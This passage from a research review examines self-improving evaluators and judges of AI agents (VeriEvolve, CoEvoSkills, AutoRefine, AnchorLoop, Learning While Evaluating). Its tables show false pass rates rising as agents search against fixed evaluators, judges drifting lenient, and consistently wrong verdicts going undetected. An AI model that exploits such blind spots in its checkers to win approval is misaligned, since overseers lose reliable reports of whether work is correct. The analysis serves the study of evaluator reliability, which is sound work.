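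The results are less reassuring at the end of the search. The table shows how GLM-5.2, the weaker of two agents, did on 30 file tasks.

| | Approved by the evaluator | Actually correct | Incorrect results approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 8 | 6 | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| After the search | 21 | 18 | 3 of 12 (25%) |

The false pass rate on the agent's final results tripled, even though the agent improved a great deal and the evaluators stayed the same. The numbers are tiny, but we should expect this because the search keeps trying when an evaluator rejects a result and stops when it approves one. Many rejected results therefore eventually become correct, while wrongly approved ones stay wrong.

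The system can revise an evaluator between searches. For one task, the agent had to copy a folder structure and put a placeholder file in each of eight empty folders, but the evaluator checked only five. The system compared the faulty result with a correct one from a stronger agent, created new test cases from the differences, and added the missing folders to the evaluator. It accepted a revision only if the new version also judged every earlier test case correctly. The system repaired all three evaluators that had approved incorrect results.

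The benchmark's checker made these repairs possible. It identified the three false passes, confirmed that the stronger agent's results were correct, and determined which evaluators were good enough to use. Experts wrote the checker by hand, so each of these steps relied on human judgment, even though no model saw the checker's code or verdicts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used an external verifier.

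They also considered a trigger that would not need one, which was to investigate whenever the two agents' approved results differed. It would have caught all three false passes but also flagged 10 of the 18 correct results.

### Hidden tests and everyday decisions as labels

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a hidden test more directly. One language model writes a skill, here a package of instructions and scripts for a task. A second model writes tests for the results without seeing the skill or the reasoning behind it. When a result passes all these tests, the system runs the skill again and applies the benchmark's hidden test. The models receive only a pass or fail result. If the skill fails, the second model writes stricter tests, and the process repeats.

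With these skills, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 71.1% of 85 professional tasks, compared with 30.6% without skills and 53.5% with skills written by people. But the system used each task's hidden test up to five times while developing the skill, and kept the version that did best on it. The 71.1% therefore doesn't measure what the system could achieve without ground truth.

The published averages also suggest how unreliable the model-written tests were. The system runs a hidden test only after its own tests have approved a result, and it stops at the first success. It ran an average of 2.4 hidden tests per task, so at least 1.4 of every 2.4 approvals, or 58%, were followed by a failure on the hidden test. Some skills may have failed only because they worked on one run and not the next. Even so, a system that stopped at its own first approval would have kept many skills that did not work.

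Ordinary work can also produce labels as a by-product. At Meta, engineers merge some of the code changes that an AI agent proposes and abandon others. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) used these decisions to rewrite the prompt of a judge that screens the agent's changes. A second model, the teacher, first sees each change with its outcome and discards the example if nothing in the change explains the outcome. For instance, an engineer might abandon good code because someone else has already solved the problem.

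The older changes in the table came mostly from earlier workflows, for which a previous version of the judge had been tuned.

| Changes and judge | Merged changes approved | Abandoned changes approved | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current changes, old judge | 12 of 20 | 12 of 23 | 0.08 |
| Current changes, new judge | 18 of 20 | 11 of 23 | 0.42 |
| Older changes, old judge | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.50 |
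| Older changes, new judge | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 |

The new judge was much better on current work, mainly because it stopped rejecting so many changes that engineers later merged. It still approved almost half of the changes they abandoned. On the older changes, it could no longer distinguish merged changes from abandoned ones. These samples are small, and 26 of the 43 current changes had also been used to select the new prompt. On the other 17, the judge approved all eight merged changes and four of the nine abandoned ones.

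The teacher may encourage leniency. Shahidi and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels in one set to see which errors the teacher would catch. It discarded 13 of 24 merged changes falsely labelled as abandoned, but kept 19 of 22 abandoned changes falsely labelled as merged. They had designed the teacher to favour protecting good changes, whereas a self-improving system would usually need one that favours rejecting bad changes.

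Another risk is that engineers who can see the judge's verdicts may tend to merge what it approves, which would turn its mistakes into labels for the next version. Most of the changes in this test came before engineers could see the verdicts, so this probably had little effect on the results. The problem would grow with continued use.

### An earlier copy of the agent is not an anchor

Liao, Zhao and Cao (2026), in *Self-Evolve With a Reference*, used AnchorLoop to train an agent to solve mathematics problems that another model invented, with no answer key. As in the experiments of Shafayat and colleagues, attempts earn a reward for matching the most common answer. AnchorLoop adds an "anchor", which is a frozen copy of the agent from the previous iteration rather than a labelled example. The frozen copy also attempts each problem.

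The reward pushes the new agent away from the old copy instead of keeping it from drifting. Let c be 1 if an attempt matches the current agent's most common answer, and h be 1 if it matches the old copy's. The training signal combines c with c − h, after adjusting each for its average and spread, so it penalises agreement with the old copy whenever the two most common answers differ.

Suppose the agent answers 12 four times, 15 twice and 9 twice in eight attempts, and the old copy's most common answer was 15. With the weights used in the main experiments, 0.4 on the first part and 0.6 on the second, the signals are about +0.94 for 12, −1.30 for 15 and −0.58 for 9. If 15 is correct, training discourages the right answer most strongly.

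Despite this, accuracy rose. With the small model Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 55.2% after three iterations, compared with 52.7% for the same kind of training without the old copy. Both versions improved in every iteration. Replacing the old copy after each iteration also worked better than always using the original model. After four iterations, accuracy was 56.3% with replacement and 53.3% with the original model.

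These results are evidence that training on self-agreement need not collapse quickly. One reason may be that the model inventing the problems is rewarded most when about half of the agent's attempts agree, which steers it away from problems that always get the same answer. The agent can also run Python programs, which gives it correct calculations if it sets them up properly. But Liao and colleagues measured accuracy only on outside benchmarks. They did not report how often the most common answer was wrong during training, which is the closest equivalent to a false pass rate here.

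### Learning only from inconsistent verdicts

Learning While Evaluating gets the least outside help of all these systems. In *Becoming Experienced Judges*, Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 choose the better of two answers to a question about an image, without ever showing it which answer was right. The judge compares each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If its choice changes, it writes feedback on its own reasoning and uses that feedback to revise a set of general instructions for later cases.

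Each verdict can be right in both orders, wrong in both, or dependent on the order. The shares below are calculated from the published figures for two benchmarks.

| | First benchmark, before | First benchmark, after | Second benchmark, before | Second benchmark, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 52.9% | 64.8% | 74.7% | 80.8% |
| Depends on the order | 19.9% | 6.0% | 13.7% | 5.3% |
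| Wrong in both orders | 27.2% | 29.2% | 11.6% | 13.9% |

Most of the verdicts that became consistent also became correct, so the judge improved without labels. But the share of consistently wrong verdicts rose slightly on both benchmarks. The system can't detect these errors, because it learns only from inconsistent verdicts. A judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, so it would never revise its instructions.

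When the judge updated its instructions using every case, its single-order accuracy rose from 62.9% to 74.5% on the first benchmark but fell from 80.8% to 79.9% on the second. Jwa and colleagues got better results on the second benchmark by updating only after inconsistent verdicts, which suggests that more self-revision is not always better.

The judge made dozens of updates in each run, far more than the evaluators in Verify by Doing. But the answers came from a fixed benchmark, so no agent was learning from the judge's choices. The judge also had to pick one answer from each pair, so it could not have approved everything even if it had become useless.

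### Are these anchors under another name?

Someone who thinks anchors are necessary could reply that all these systems have them in some form. The table shows what each system receives from outside its own models.

| System | Outside information | Were false passes measured? | Length of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify by Doing | Files and application records | For revisions of the agent, not for outputs | 3 rounds per task, then a reset |
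| Static-analysis queries | A list of 14 types of flaw | Yes | A fixed budget of messages in each run |
| VeriEvolve | Verdicts from the benchmark's checker, between searches | Yes | Usually up to 15 rounds per search and 3 rounds of repair |
| CoEvoSkills | Pass or fail from a hidden test | Not directly | Up to 5 hidden tests per task |
| AutoRefine | Engineers' decisions to merge or abandon | Yes | Up to 5 iterations |
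| AnchorLoop | Results of Python programs | No | 3 or 4 iterations |
| Learning While Evaluating | None beyond the cases themselves | Not applicable, since it chooses between two answers | One pass through 1,000 to 1,247 pairs |

The reply holds for VeriEvolve, CoEvoSkills and AutoRefine. Each receives verdicts from outside its own models, and these can show that an approval was wrong. In CoEvoSkills, the verdicts apply to the agent's latest work, which arguably makes them more useful than a fixed set of old examples. None of the three needed hand-labeled examples for the run, but people had already written the tests or made the decisions.

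The reply does not fit the other four. In Verify by Doing, a customer record is evidence that the evaluator still has to interpret, and when the evaluator misread a file's timestamp, it had no label to correct it. Nothing checks the language model that critiques the static-analysis queries, AnchorLoop's old copy can be wrong, and Learning While Evaluating has only its own verdicts. If "anchor" covered any outside evidence, almost every evaluator would have one, since it at least sees the work it grades, and the word would no longer help predict which evaluators collapse.

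All four systems also have a design feature that prevents blanket approval. Verify by Doing and Learning While Evaluating compare candidates, so praising them all equally achieves nothing. The critic of the static-analysis queries looks for flaws that the queries missed. In AnchorLoop, attempts that all give the same answer produce no training signal. These features keep an evaluator from being rewarded for ignoring the work, which may explain why none of the four became vacuous the way Double Ratchet's metric did without its anchor guards.

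They offer less protection against errors that every part of the system shares. Lin and colleagues note that their agent, evaluator and reviewer may all misread the same evidence. Comparison has another limit, because the better of two attempts may still be bad. Verify by Doing submitted its preferred attempt on every office task, and 63% of those attempts failed.
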